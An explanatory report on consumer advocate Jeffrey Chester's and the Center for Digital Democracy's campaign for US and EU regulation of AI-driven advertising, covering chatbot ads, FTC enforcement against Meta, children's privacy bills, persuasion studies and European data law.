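# Jeffrey Chester's case for consumer-protection regulation of AI in the US and EU

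## Who is Jeffrey Chester, and what harm does he say AI does to consumers?

Jeffrey Chester is an American consumer advocate who has campaigned against data-driven advertising since the 1990s. He directs the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD), a research and advocacy group founded in Washington, D.C., in 2001. He focuses on commercial surveillance, the collection and analysis of data about people in order to sell to them or influence them. Its most familiar product is surveillance advertising, which companies target using data they have gathered or inferred about people. Chester argues that generative AI, which produces text, images and conversation, is strengthening this system, and that governments should restrain it through consumer-protection and privacy law.

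In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does much of that work. It enforces consumer-protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Congress has never passed a general consumer privacy law, so advocates who object to how a company uses data often have to argue that the practice violates Section 5.

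### From children's websites to streaming television

Before CDD, Chester and the communications scholar Kathryn Montgomery ran the Center for Media Education. In *Trump's TikTok Deal Would Further Entrench Big Tech Surveillance*, Chester (2025) recalls it as one of very few groups that opposed tracking for targeted marketing when the web first turned to advertising for income. The group failed to stop the tracking of adults but won some protections for children. In 1996 it published *Web of Deception*, a report on websites that used games, prizes and cartoon characters to get personal details from children, and it asked the FTC to investigate one of them, KidsCom. Two years later Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13.

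The campaigners' influence on this is hard to measure. Chester (2026), in *CDD Tells Trump FTC to Regulate Commercial Surveillance Pricing*, describes CDD as "largely responsible" for the Act. CDD did not exist in 1998, so any credit belongs to its predecessor. By then the FTC had also surveyed children's websites itself and asked Congress for legislation. The later record is easier to trace. In 2018 CDD and the group now called Fairplay complained to the FTC that YouTube was breaking COPPA. Golin (2025), testifying for Fairplay in Vermont, credited that complaint with the 2019 settlement, in which Google paid a record fine and agreed to limit data collection and targeted advertising on videos made for children.

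Chester and Montgomery returned to the same theme in October 2024 with the CDD report *How TV Watches Us*. The report covers streaming television, where the set, the app and the advertiser can all record what a household watches. They warned that generative AI would let marketers make thousands of versions of one commercial, each tailored to a different viewer. They presented AI as the newest part of an advertising business they had been describing for decades, and Chester still does.

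### The TikTok article

Chester wrote his October 2025 article in response to President Trump's plan to transfer TikTok's American operation to a group of investors that included the software company Oracle. Most of the American debate concerned the Chinese government's possible access to TikTok's data. Chester called that a legitimate issue but argued that Google, Meta and Amazon are as serious a threat because, like TikTok, they harvest data, work closely with brands and advertising-technology firms, and now use generative AI to get more out of both the data and the partnerships. According to the reports he relied on, TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, would keep the advertising and e-commerce side in any case, so advertisers would carry on as before.

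Chester wrote that if the internet has an "original sin", it was letting platforms, brand advertisers and data brokers turn it into a centralised apparatus that puts marketers ahead of the needs of a civil and equitable society. He blames industry lobbyists and their political allies for the lack of a federal privacy law. He thinks generative AI has brought an equally important moment, because today's online giants are adopting it before any such rules exist.

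In the article, Chester also predicted that AI companies were poised to become "new, ad-saturated marketplaces". When OpenAI introduced a shopping-research tool in ChatGPT that November, Chester (2025) posted that generative AI was advancing in commercial surveillance worldwide while American policymakers failed to protect the public. OpenAI began to sell advertising in ChatGPT less than three months later, so he was right about the direction of the business. He also claimed in the article that AI makes the advertising more powerful, but he gave no measurements to support this.

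### How the persuasion pipeline works

CDD's deputy director, Katharina Kopp, wrote its detailed account of the mechanism. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026) examines AI advertising aimed at children and teenagers in California. The report is dated June, and CDD released it on 13 August. Chester advised on strategy and references, and Montgomery reviewed the text, but Kopp presents the analysis and conclusions as her own. She used Anthropic's Claude as a research and drafting assistant and states that she read every cited source in the original.

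Kopp divides the business into six layers: data collection, profiling, targeting, creative generation, interaction and measurement. Her first example is Rose Amber, an AI adviser that the cosmetics company Fenty Beauty launched in Meta's messaging app WhatsApp in April 2026. Fenty wanted it to feel "like a text from a friend". A sixteen-year-old might open the chat and write that her skin breaks out before exams and every foundation she buys looks orange.

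Data collection has already happened. She might have typed three words into a search box, but in a conversation she explains herself, and the adviser can ask a follow-up question. Kopp describes this as a move from passive observation to active solicitation, in which people talk as they would to a friend and disclose more, and more intimate, information.

Profiling comes next, and here Kopp puts the most weight on something new, which CDD calls cohort-level inference. The term means predicting how a person will respond from the behaviour of similar people, without needing a stored record about that person. It works roughly like this:

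1. A company trains a model on the behaviour of a very large number of past users: what they typed or watched, what the company showed them, and what they did next.
2. The trained model holds statistical links between signals and responses. It need not hold a file on anyone.
3. A new user arrives, and the software feeds the signals of her present session into the model, such as her words, the hour, or how long she lingers on a video.
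4. The model returns an estimate, for instance that people who write as she does buy more often after a fan's video than after a discount code.
5. The software acts on the estimate at once. The company may keep it or throw it away.

TikTok's feed is an everyday example of this process. A new user who has told the app nothing about herself first sees generic videos, but within one session the app infers her likely interests, and often an age range, from what she watches, replays and skips. The legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman calls such predictions "information that might be about you". The rights to see, correct or delete personal data are of little use against a prediction that nobody kept. However, Kopp notes that California counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of a consumer. The gap she identifies is therefore limited to estimates that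 a company discards and estimates about a group that it never links to an identifiable person, which is narrower than "AI needs no data" implies. Rose Amber does not illustrate this gap well, because a WhatsApp account is tied to a telephone number.

In the targeting layer, advertisers increasingly state only a goal, such as a sale, and leave the platform's software to find the people most likely to respond. Meta's Advantage+ system can override the audience an advertiser asked for. Kopp cites two audits. In 2019, Muhammad Ali and colleagues found that Facebook's own delivery system skewed job and housing advertisements by gender and race, and in 2024, Princeton researchers found a racial skew in Meta's delivery of college advertisements. She reasons that age must work the same way. If teenagers click more on fast-food advertisements, the software will send them more, whether or not anyone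 selected teenagers as the audience. Her extrapolation is reasonable, but the audits tested race and gender, not age.

In a chat, AI creates the advertising while it interacts with the consumer. The adviser writes its reply for this girl, mixes product suggestions with creators' videos and fans' reviews, and adjusts as she answers. Two kinds of memory make this possible. Within a session, the application sends the recent conversation back to the model with each new message. It may also save selected facts, such as a name or a worry, and reinsert them in a session weeks later. Outside chat, the same tools produce conventional advertising in bulk. The food company Mondelez has made an eight-second video for Milka chocolate whose background changes with the consumer it targets.

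The conversation ends with a link to Fenty's shop, and whether she clicks and buys is then measured. Many retailers now send this data from their own servers directly to the platforms, where a browser's privacy settings have little effect. The platform can use the result to adjust what the next customer sees.

Kopp documents the conversation, the recommendations, the link and the partnership with Meta. She adds that since December 2025 Meta has used people's interactions with its AI tools to personalise advertising, and concludes that the girl's chat is also "a targeting signal". But her account of Rose Amber gives no evidence that a conversation with a brand's adviser counts as an interaction with Meta's own AI, which her conclusion requires.

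Chester presents it as a general fact that AI systems use what they learn from one child to sell to others, though whether they do is usually unknown, according to his own organisation's research. In the Center for Digital Democracy's *AI and Platform Companies Are Building an Unaccountable Persuasion Pipeline* (2026), the press release that accompanied the report, he says of a teenager using one of these systems, "Every exchange teaches the system how to sell to the next child". Kopp, however, writes that whether a company retains, reuses or discards an inference varies from system to system and is rarely visible from outside.

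### Which chatbots carry advertising

Kopp surveyed products from nine companies between April and June 2026. She graded the public evidence for each finding as high if the company or strong documentation confirmed the practice, medium if the evidence was strong but indirect, and low if there was little evidence. Seven of the nine companies were confirmed or likely to show ads in AI chat, to use chats to target ads elsewhere, or both. The table gives her findings for five of the seven.

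| Product | Advertising in the chat | Use of chats to choose advertising | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | None | Yes, since 16 December 2025 | High |
| Google Gemini | None in the app; some in AI Mode, Google's AI-powered search | Unclear, probably yes | Medium |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Yes, since 9 February 2026, on the Free and Go plans | Yes, by default in the US | High |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, with a "Sponsored" label | Yes, drawing on the whole conversation | High |
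| Amazon's Alexa for Shopping | Yes, as sponsored products and prompts | Matches advertisements to the shopper's question | High |

The other two are Snap and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Only Anthropic had committed to staying free of advertising. TikTok had no standalone chatbot, though AI runs its advertising system. The "seven of nine" count therefore combines several practices and two degrees of confidence. Meta AI and the Gemini app showed no advertisements in June 2026.

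ChatGPT shows how quickly a company can build the rest of an advertising system once it starts selling space. OpenAI places ads below the answer, and in the US it by default uses current and past conversations and saved memories to choose them. Advertisers receive only aggregate figures. Sales reached an annual rate of $100 million in about six weeks. OpenAI initially required advertisers to commit at least $200,000, but it dropped the minimum in May. By early June it had added conversion tracking, which shows whether a click led to a sale, and an option to pay per action instead of per view. It also opened its first European market, the United Kingdom, where personalised advertising requires the user's explicit consent.

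Snapchat brings advertising closer to the conversation by letting brands run their own chat agents among a user's ordinary chats, which it has done since April 2026. The first partner was Experian, a credit bureau, whose agent answers questions about money and steers people towards particular loans and credit cards. A single light-grey "Ad" label marks the exchange as advertising. Walmart has tested putting advertising in the answer itself. A shopper who asks its assistant, Sparky, for a good protein powder can receive a reply that names a brand because the brand paid. Kopp found, however, that the ad formats companies had disclosed for the big general-purpose chatbots mostly kept the advertisement separate from the answer. Chester's picture of a machine that optimises against a girl "as she types" therefore fits Sparky and Snapchat's agents better than it fits ChatGPT.

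CDD's August release repeated the June findings. The main development it has reported since then is Meta's settlement with state attorneys general over harm to young users, which CDD says is worth roughly $17 billion over ten years. In CDD's statement of 26 August 2026, Kopp welcomed the changes Meta had agreed to, including an overnight shutdown of Instagram for minors, a cap on daily use and the removal of "like" counts. But she complained that the settlement left Meta's business model unchanged, and none of the changes she listed concerns advertising.

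### What experiments show

Companies certainly advertise in and around chatbots. Researchers have now run some good experiments on whether people notice this advertising and whether AI persuades them better than older methods did.

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Tang and colleagues had 179 people complete tasks with chatbots, some of which included personalised product promotion in their answers. Participants struggled to spot the advertising and rated answers with unlabelled advertising more highly. When the researchers told them about it, participants called the practice manipulative and intrusive. The study supports CDD's claim that people miss advertising inside an answer, but it is less relevant to advertising in a labelled box below the answer.

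Findings are mixed on how much more persuasive personal data makes AI. This matters to Chester's argument because he believes that surveillance gives the advertising its force. Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age, gender and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 percent higher than in a debate between two people. Without those details, it had no statistically significant advantage. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that tailoring a message to the individual added little, while training the models further for persuasion and giving them better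 instructions added much more.

Both of those studies concerned political and social questions, but Kopp also cites a study of advertising. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Elyas Meguellati and colleagues compared AI-written advertisements with human-written ones. Among 400 participants, AI advertisements tailored to personality did no better than human ones. Another 800 participants chose untailored AI advertisements, which used general appeals such as authority or scarcity, over human ones 59 percent of the time. If results like these hold up, a chatbot may not need to know much about a customer to sell to her. That would weaken the link Chester draws between tracking and persuasion and strengthen Kopp's view that limits on stored data cannot solve the problem alone.

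There is much less evidence on children. Kopp writes that every persuasion experiment in the literature used adults, and that direct research on how AI marketing affects minors "remains scarce". She relies instead on developmental psychology, which finds that children under eight generally cannot recognise that an advertisement is meant to persuade them. Older children can, but they rarely apply that knowledge while they are being entertained, and a conversation gives them few cues to do so. Surveys have found that 64 percent of American teenagers have used AI chatbots, and that 23 percent say they trust AI companions (chatbots that simulate a friend or partner) "quite a bit" or "completely".

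All this makes harm likely enough to worry about, but it does not show that the advertising causes lasting harm. Kopp also cites teenagers who killed themselves after long attachments to companion chatbots, though she acknowledges that such harms appeared before advertising had fully entered these products. Those deaths are evidence about emotional dependence, not the effects of advertising. No study has yet followed anyone long enough to find out how a sponsored skin-care tip affects a sixteen-year-old over five years.

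### What the companies say about safeguards

Several of the companies say they already keep this advertising away from minors. Meta uses only age and location to target ads to users it identifies as under 18, so their conversations with its AI should not affect the ads they see. OpenAI says that during its test it shows no ads to users who report being under 18 or whose age its software predicts to be under 18, and none near topics such as health or politics. It also says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Microsoft does not personalise ads for children's accounts in Copilot, although those accounts may still show ads.

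The Center for Digital Democracy answers that every such promise depends on the company knowing which users are children. The advertising system treats a fourteen-year-old who gave a false birth date as an adult. OpenAI's commitment covers only the test period, and no outside party has audited the model that estimates users' ages. These objections are fair, and the companies could meet the last one by allowing an outside audit.

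CDD has not been entirely consistent on this point. In a March 2026 CDD press release, Kopp said that most major platforms "already know which of their users are children" and avoid admitting it because the knowledge brings legal duties. By August she was warning that Meta's protections depend on its identifying minors correctly. Both can be true if companies identify children well enough to sell to them but do so poorly when it would cost them money, as Kopp clearly suspects. Published error rates for the age-prediction systems, broken down by age, would do much to settle the question.

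## What does he want the FTC and Congress to do?

Chester wants the FTC to bring cases under Section 5, and he wants Congress to pass laws to cover what Section 5 does not. His most detailed request to the agency concerns Meta. On 1 October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising and content, with no opt-out. Four weeks after the announcement, 36 organisations asked the FTC to stop the plan. CDD and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another Washington privacy group, signed first, and Chester was one of two contacts.

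In the Center for Digital Democracy's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), the groups based their case partly on Section 5, which covers most American businesses, and partly on an FTC order that binds only Meta.

### The Section 5 argument

Under Section 5, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it bears on their choices. The groups argued that people expect a company not to use their private chats with an assistant for advertising unless it clearly tells them otherwise. Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 and later disclosed that it used chats for training, but according to the groups it did not mention advertising until October 2025. It then emailed users a brief notice about personalising "your experiences and ads".

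Deception would be hard to prove because Meta told people eleven weeks ahead. The FTC would have to show that a reasonable user would miss or misunderstand the notice, and the groups offered no survey or test of that. They also made opt-in consent part of the claim, although clear notice normally cures an omission even if users don't agree to the practice. A win on deception might therefore get users only a better notice.

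Unfairness could achieve more, because a practice can be unfair even when the company is open about it. The FTC must prove three things:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The groups listed the injuries as loss of privacy, chilled speech, discrimination through profiling, and reputational or psychological risk. They added that feeds tuned for engagement could expose minors to harmful content. These injuries are plausible, but Meta had not yet started the practice, so the groups could not point to anyone hurt by it. The FTC's long-standing policy also treats financial loss and danger to health or safety as the usual forms of injury, and emotional distress alone is rarely enough.

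The lack of an opt-out helps the groups argue that users can't reasonably avoid the harm. Meta could reply that adults who object can choose not to use its chatbot, but that argument applies only to people who know what Meta does with the chats.

The letter is weakest on the third part, where the groups asserted without giving reasons that the benefits do not outweigh the harm. They did not consider how much users value a free chatbot or more relevant ads, or whether Meta could fund the service with ads not based on users' chats.

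### The argument from Meta's 2020 order

In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order. The settlement led to a new consent order, which took effect in 2020. Such orders matter because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek penalties from one that breaks an order.

According to the groups, the order requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of each new or modified practice, document its safeguards and keep the records. Meta must also obtain an independent assessment every two years and produce quarterly reviews that the FTC can request. The groups argued that using chats for advertising is plainly a "new or modified" practice.

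Under this argument, the FTC would not need to prove injury, but the order's duties are mostly procedural. A company can assess a risk, write down its safeguards and go ahead. The groups did not allege that Meta had skipped the assessment. The order also forbids Meta from misrepresenting how private it keeps people's information, but a case on that ground would again depend on the notice.

The groups made five requests of the FTC:

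1. Say publicly whether it has reviewed Meta's risk assessments, determine whether Meta misled users, and publish the findings.
2. Open a formal Section 5 investigation.
3. Make Meta suspend the practice until the FTC has finished investigating and approved it.
4. Finish the changes to the 2020 order that it proposed in 2023, including a ban on making money from minors' data.
5. Issue guidance that chatbot conversations are presumptively sensitive, so that companies need adults' opt-in consent and may not monetise minors' conversations at all.

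Meta went ahead on 16 December. The FTC appears to have published no reply to the letter, and Meta declined to comment on it, according to Smalley's *Coalition calls on FTC to block Meta from using chatbot interactions*. The FTC was already studying part of the problem. In September 2025 it had ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how their chatbots affect children and how the companies make money from users' engagement. It used its power to conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so this was not a case against Meta.

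The fourth request is now held up in court. The 2023 proposal would stop Meta from using minors' data to target advertising or feed its algorithms. It would also block new products until an outside assessor found no weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme. The FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause* relies on a statute that lets the agency reopen an order when facts or law have changed or the public interest requires it. All three commissioners voted to issue the proposal, but Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from "Monetizing" Minors' Data* reports that one of them, the Democrat Alvaro Bedoya, doubted whether the restriction on minors' data was closely enough related to Meta's earlier violations.

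Meta sued to stop the process. A federal judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction, but an appeals court reversed him in May 2025, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. That October, the groups complained that the FTC had paused its own proceedings, and EPIC accused it of "slow-walking" the case. In April 2026, government lawyers were still defending the FTC's right to reopen the order, as Yuan and Swift (2026) reported in *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening*. At a hearing in November, Meta argued that the court alone has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. If the judge agrees, the FTC could not impose the new restrictions by itself.

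### Surveillance pricing

Chester made a broader demand in September 2026, in response to an FTC proposal on personalised pricing. In this practice, which he calls surveillance pricing, a company uses personal data to estimate what a customer will pay and sets the price accordingly. The FTC proposed that businesses should clearly disclose when a price depends on personal data, and on what basis, if people would reasonably expect it not to, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said the agency has no legal authority to ban the practice "in all circumstances", according to MLex's *US FTC seeking input on enforcement policy on personalized pricing* (2026).

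Chester told the FTC to withdraw the proposal and bring Section 5 cases against the collection and use of data that make such pricing possible. He wrote that decades of research show that disclosure "doesn't work", though he cited none of it. He directed most of his criticism at retail media, the advertising businesses that shops build on records of what their customers buy. For example, the supermarket chain Kroger owns a data company, 84.51, that uses information about more than 62 million households to send targeted digital coupons, so two customers can see the same price on a box of cereal and pay different amounts at the till.

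He also asked the FTC to investigate Dollar General, a discount chain that offers advertisers access to more than 100 million shoppers. He complained that United Airlines promotes its advertising business by telling marketers that 85 percent of travellers make unplanned purchases.

These examples show that companies tailor offers to individuals, but not that anyone paid more than they otherwise would have, and a coupon taken alone lowers a price. A Section 5 case would need evidence of injury that Chester's comment does not supply. But Ferguson's legal point does not rule out what Chester wants, because the FTC can challenge a particular scheme as unfair even if it lacks the power to ban all personalised pricing. EPIC and other consumer groups also urged the agency to treat surveillance pricing as an unfair practice. Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start,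 But Not a Finish Line* (2026) takes a milder line than Chester, as its title indicates.

Chester's hostility to disclosure is in tension with CDD's demand that companies reveal what their AI systems optimise for. The two differ mainly in who would use the information. A shopper who learns that her data affected the price of nappies can pay or go elsewhere, but she still won't know what other people paid. If a regulator learns that a system maximises repeat purchases, it can check whether the system does so by exploiting teenagers. CDD's August 2026 press release also accepts that companies should label advertising for consumers, but calls disclosure "a floor". That position is easier to defend than Chester's flat statement that disclosure does not work.

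### What CDD wants from Congress

CDD has long wanted a general federal privacy law. Congress came closest in 2022, when the American Data Privacy and Protection Act cleared a House committee but never got a floor vote. A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in 2024. In August 2026 CDD still called such a law "necessary and overdue".

Its more immediate aim is the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA 2.0. The bill would extend the 1998 Act's protections to teenagers, ban targeted advertising to the young people it covers, limit the data companies collect and let families delete it. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger package that did not become law. Senators Edward Markey and Bill Cassidy reintroduced it in March 2025, and the Senate has since passed it again. Kopp welcomed the vote and urged the House to pass a strong version.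 In November 2026 nearly every state attorney general was asking Congress for more online protection for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

Kopp also praised the Senate bill for leaving states free to pass stronger rules. CDD opposes pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. CDD counts more than a hundred AI laws in over three dozen states and says that none targets AI-driven advertising. Pre-emption would therefore hurt CDD's campaign mainly by blocking laws that states have not yet written, including the one it is seeking in California.

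Kopp thinks that even a strong privacy law would leave a gap, because such laws govern personal data and miss cohort-level inferences that nobody stores. She adds that privacy laws often exempt a platform's advertising when it uses data the platform collected itself. COPPA 2.0 would help only in part, because it too governs personal data. Her report, *The Persuasion Pipeline*, therefore proposes four principles for laws about what AI systems do:

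1. **Make commercial influence visible.** Companies would disclose what their systems maximise, including the software that chooses advertising.
2. **Ban the most harmful capabilities.** Companies could not advertise to children in these AI environments or, as a fallback, could not target or personalise such advertising. They also could not optimise for how persuadable a child is, infer emotions for commercial purposes, or feed the results of advertising back into the system that targets it.
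3. **Judge companies by outcomes.** Duties would depend on what a system does to minors as a group, whether or not the company admits knowing that a particular user is a child.
4. **Put the burden on the company.** Targeting data could not flow into these systems or out of them, a user's consent would not excuse a banned practice, and independent auditors would test the models for commercial influence.

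Kopp wrote these principles for California but intends Congress and other states to use them too. The third would remove companies' incentive to avoid finding out which users are children. The second would be harder to write into a statute. All advertising is meant to persuade, so legislators would need a test that distinguishes optimising for persuadability from ordinary efforts to find an advertisement that works.

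### Relying on an agency he calls weak

Chester wants the FTC to act, though he has criticised it for years. He attacked its 2019 Facebook settlement because it relied on internal compliance procedures and left the company's business intact. Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against it for similar reasons. Six years later, CDD and its allies asked the FTC to enforce those same procedures. Using a weak order is reasonable when no better one exists, but his earlier criticism is a reason to expect little from it.

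His confidence fell further in March 2025, when President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Slaughter and Bedoya. In a statement the next day, Chester said the FTC had become a "special interest lapdog". He argued that Amazon, Google, Meta and TikTok wanted no oversight just as generative AI was about to change how people shop. CDD and 24 other groups asked Congress to investigate and to block Trump's nominee until the two got their jobs back.

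Chester also treated the firings as illegal. That July, a federal judge agreed, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that let Congress protect commissioners from dismissal without cause. But on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Slaughter's dismissal was lawful, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court held the protections unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains.

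The ruling defeats the legal claim but strengthens Chester's practical worry, because a president can now remove commissioners who pursue cases he dislikes. Only two commissioners were left to vote on the pricing proposal. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration had already called on the FTC to review investigations and existing orders that "unduly burden AI innovation" (Mondaq, *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*). In letters to AI companies about chatbot advertising, Markey (2026) pointed out that the FTC had deleted a blog post and a staff paper warning about such practices.

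"Lapdog" is still an overstatement, because the FTC continues to bring children's privacy cases and Ferguson has repeatedly promised to enforce COPPA strictly. But CDD disputes how well that work protects children. In March 2026, CDD, EPIC and Fairplay objected to an FTC policy that lets services identify which users are children by collecting information from every user, including children, without parental consent.

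Chester has few federal options besides the FTC because Congress has not passed the laws he wants. In April 2025 CDD called the FTC's role "irreplaceable" while warning that Elon Musk's associates might be dismantling the agency. State attorneys general can act without the FTC, as their settlement with Meta showed, but they too need a law that covers the conduct.

### The case against advertising limits

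Ferguson objected to this agenda before he became chairman, dissenting in part from a September 2024 FTC staff report on social media and video streaming. He shared some of the staff's concerns about data collection but rejected their hostility to targeted advertising, which pays for services that people use for free. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), a law firm's account of his Senate testimony, reports that under his leadership the FTC ties its remedies to actual harm and leaves broad rules on AI and privacy to Congress. That approach follows the third part of the unfairness test in the FTC Act, where the Meta letter's case is weakest.

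Economists have found that restricting the data used to target advertising can hurt advertisers and video creators. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022), Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues used experiments with more than 70,000 advertisers to estimate that losing data from other apps and websites would raise the median cost of winning a customer from about $44 to $60, with signs that small advertisers would suffer more. In *COPPAcalypse?* (2023), Garrett Johnson and colleagues studied the YouTube settlement that followed CDD and Fairplay's complaint. After YouTube stopped personalising advertising on children's videos, children's channels produced 13 percent less content and their views fell by 22 percent. The largest channels gained share, a result that opponents of media concentration would not want.

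Neither study settles the matter. The first measured costs to advertisers but not what people lose when companies track them, and some of its researchers had worked for Meta. Fewer commercial videos may not be a loss to children. CDD can also point out that a company can sell advertising without profiling users, since a chatbot can show an advertisement for running shoes to anyone who asks about them. That answers the objection to limits on personalisation, but not the objection to CDD's first preference, ending all advertising to children in these systems. Somebody would then have to pay for the service in another way, or children would lose access.

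The First Amendment is another obstacle. Courts protect truthful advertising for lawful products. To restrict it, a government must generally show that the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. Vermont had let others use the same records for other purposes, and the Court objected that the state had singled out marketers and their message.

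Kopp's proposed bans carry a similar risk because they single out commercial persuasion. A privacy law that covered nearly every use of personal data would be easier to defend, though it would leave the gap that worries her. CDD has a stronger case where an advertisement misleads people about what it is, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Courts also let governments do more to protect children than adults, but they have struck down broad restrictions passed for that purpose.

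## What does he take from European law, and what has he done to defend it?

The European Union has a general privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but the US Congress has never passed one. Chester has asked American companies to treat the GDPR as their minimum standard everywhere. He has worked for this mostly through the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a forum of more than 70 US and European consumer and digital-rights groups. Its members agree on joint recommendations and present them to both governments. Each policy committee has one US and one European chair.

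TACD has no formal power, and its influence is hard to isolate. In its *Activity Report 2023-2024*, it takes credit for the US decision in October 2023 to stop backing trade rules that would have limited the regulation of algorithms, but members of Congress had also pressed for that decision.

Chester was the US co-chair of TACD's Digital Policy Committee in 2018. Calli Schroeder of EPIC held the post by June 2023, and Maria Villegas Bravo, also of EPIC, holds it now. Chester still takes part, and he spoke at a TACD event on AI and advertising technology in March 2024, but other people signed TACD's main letters on AI.

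### The 2018 letters

On 9 April 2018, Chester and his European co-chair, Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. Zuckerberg was about to testify to Congress about Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data. Chester and Myrstad asked Facebook to adopt the GDPR as a "baseline standard" for all its services and to explain to Congress how it would do so (Chester and Myrstad, 2018).

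On 24 May, the day before the GDPR began to apply, 28 groups made the same request of Google, Amazon and other large companies, including advertisers such as Nestlé and Walmart. Chester was a press contact, and Kopp spoke for CDD. The groups argued that if these companies were about to protect hundreds of millions of Europeans, they could clearly protect everyone else. CDD's copy of the announcement calls for "the same" rules, while Public Citizen's *If Companies Can Protect User Data in Europe* (2018) calls only for "essentially the same" ones.

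Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook would offer the same privacy controls around the world. That month, however, Reuters reported in *Facebook to put 1.5 billion users out of reach of new EU privacy law* (2018) that the company was moving users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish subsidiary's terms to its American ones. Those users could get the new settings but could no longer enforce European rights against the Irish company. Microsoft went further by extending the GDPR's main rights to consumers worldwide, as Julie Brill announced in *Microsoft's commitment to GDPR, privacy and putting customers in control of their own data* (2018). Her announcement came three days before the 28 groups published their letter, so the letter can't have prompted it. None of the companies the groups named appears to have accepted the whole GDPR as a binding standard for Americans.

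### TACD on AI

On 20 June 2023, Myrstad and Schroeder signed a TACD letter to President Biden about generative AI. TACD (2023) asked governments on both sides of the Atlantic to enforce existing law against harmful uses of the technology, to be cautious about using it in public services, and to pass new laws. The letter covers personal data in training sets, bias, misinformation, market concentration and AI's energy use. It mentions manipulation once but does not mention advertising, which is Chester's main concern.

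TACD's *Advancing Responsible AI* sets out ten demands, including bans on some applications, a right to human review of important decisions, and independent audits of high-risk systems before they go on sale. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, does not fully meet the demand for audits because it lets most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance.

TACD and the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), a federation of national consumer groups, had already raised this problem in response to an AI roadmap that EU and US officials had drawn up together. The roadmap did not specify who should assess AI systems, and the two organisations thought manufacturers would have a conflict of interest if they assessed their own. They also feared that officials would agree on joint definitions of terms such as "bias" before legislators had finished writing their own laws.

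Chester himself seems to have said very little about the AI Act or the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms. His November 2025 posts attack the EU's plans to loosen its digital laws but name neither Act. The detailed defence of both comes from TACD.

### What the European rules cover

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. Three matter most for advertising: the person consents, the company needs the data to perform a contract with her, or it has a "legitimate interest" that her rights do not override. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed Facebook's options by ruling that users could not reasonably expect the company to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even though the service was free.

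The GDPR also fills much of the gap that Kopp sees in American privacy law, because it regulates the use of personal data as well as its storage. If a girl with an account tells a chatbot about her skin, the company processes her data when it feeds her words into a model, even if it discards the resulting estimate a second later. But the GDPR still lets companies profile adults who validly consent, whereas Kopp wants some practices banned even if the user agrees.

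The DSA contains two advertising bans that apply even if the user consents. Article 26 forbids online platforms to show advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. Article 28 forbids them to show advertisements based on profiling that uses a person's data if they know "with reasonable certainty" that she is a minor. Instagram could not lawfully use a fourteen-year-old's chats to choose the advertisements in her feed if it knew she was a minor, but it could still choose an advertisement based on the video beside it. Under Article 28, platforms need not collect extra data to find out who is a minor, so the article does not solve the problem of false birth dates that CDD complains about in the US.

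Both bans apply only to "online platforms", which the DSA defines as services that store information for users and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot does not obviously fit that definition, and private messaging generally falls outside it. The bans would therefore probably not cover Rose Amber, the chatbot that gives cosmetics advice on WhatsApp, though the GDPR and the EU's law on unfair commercial practices would still apply to its maker.

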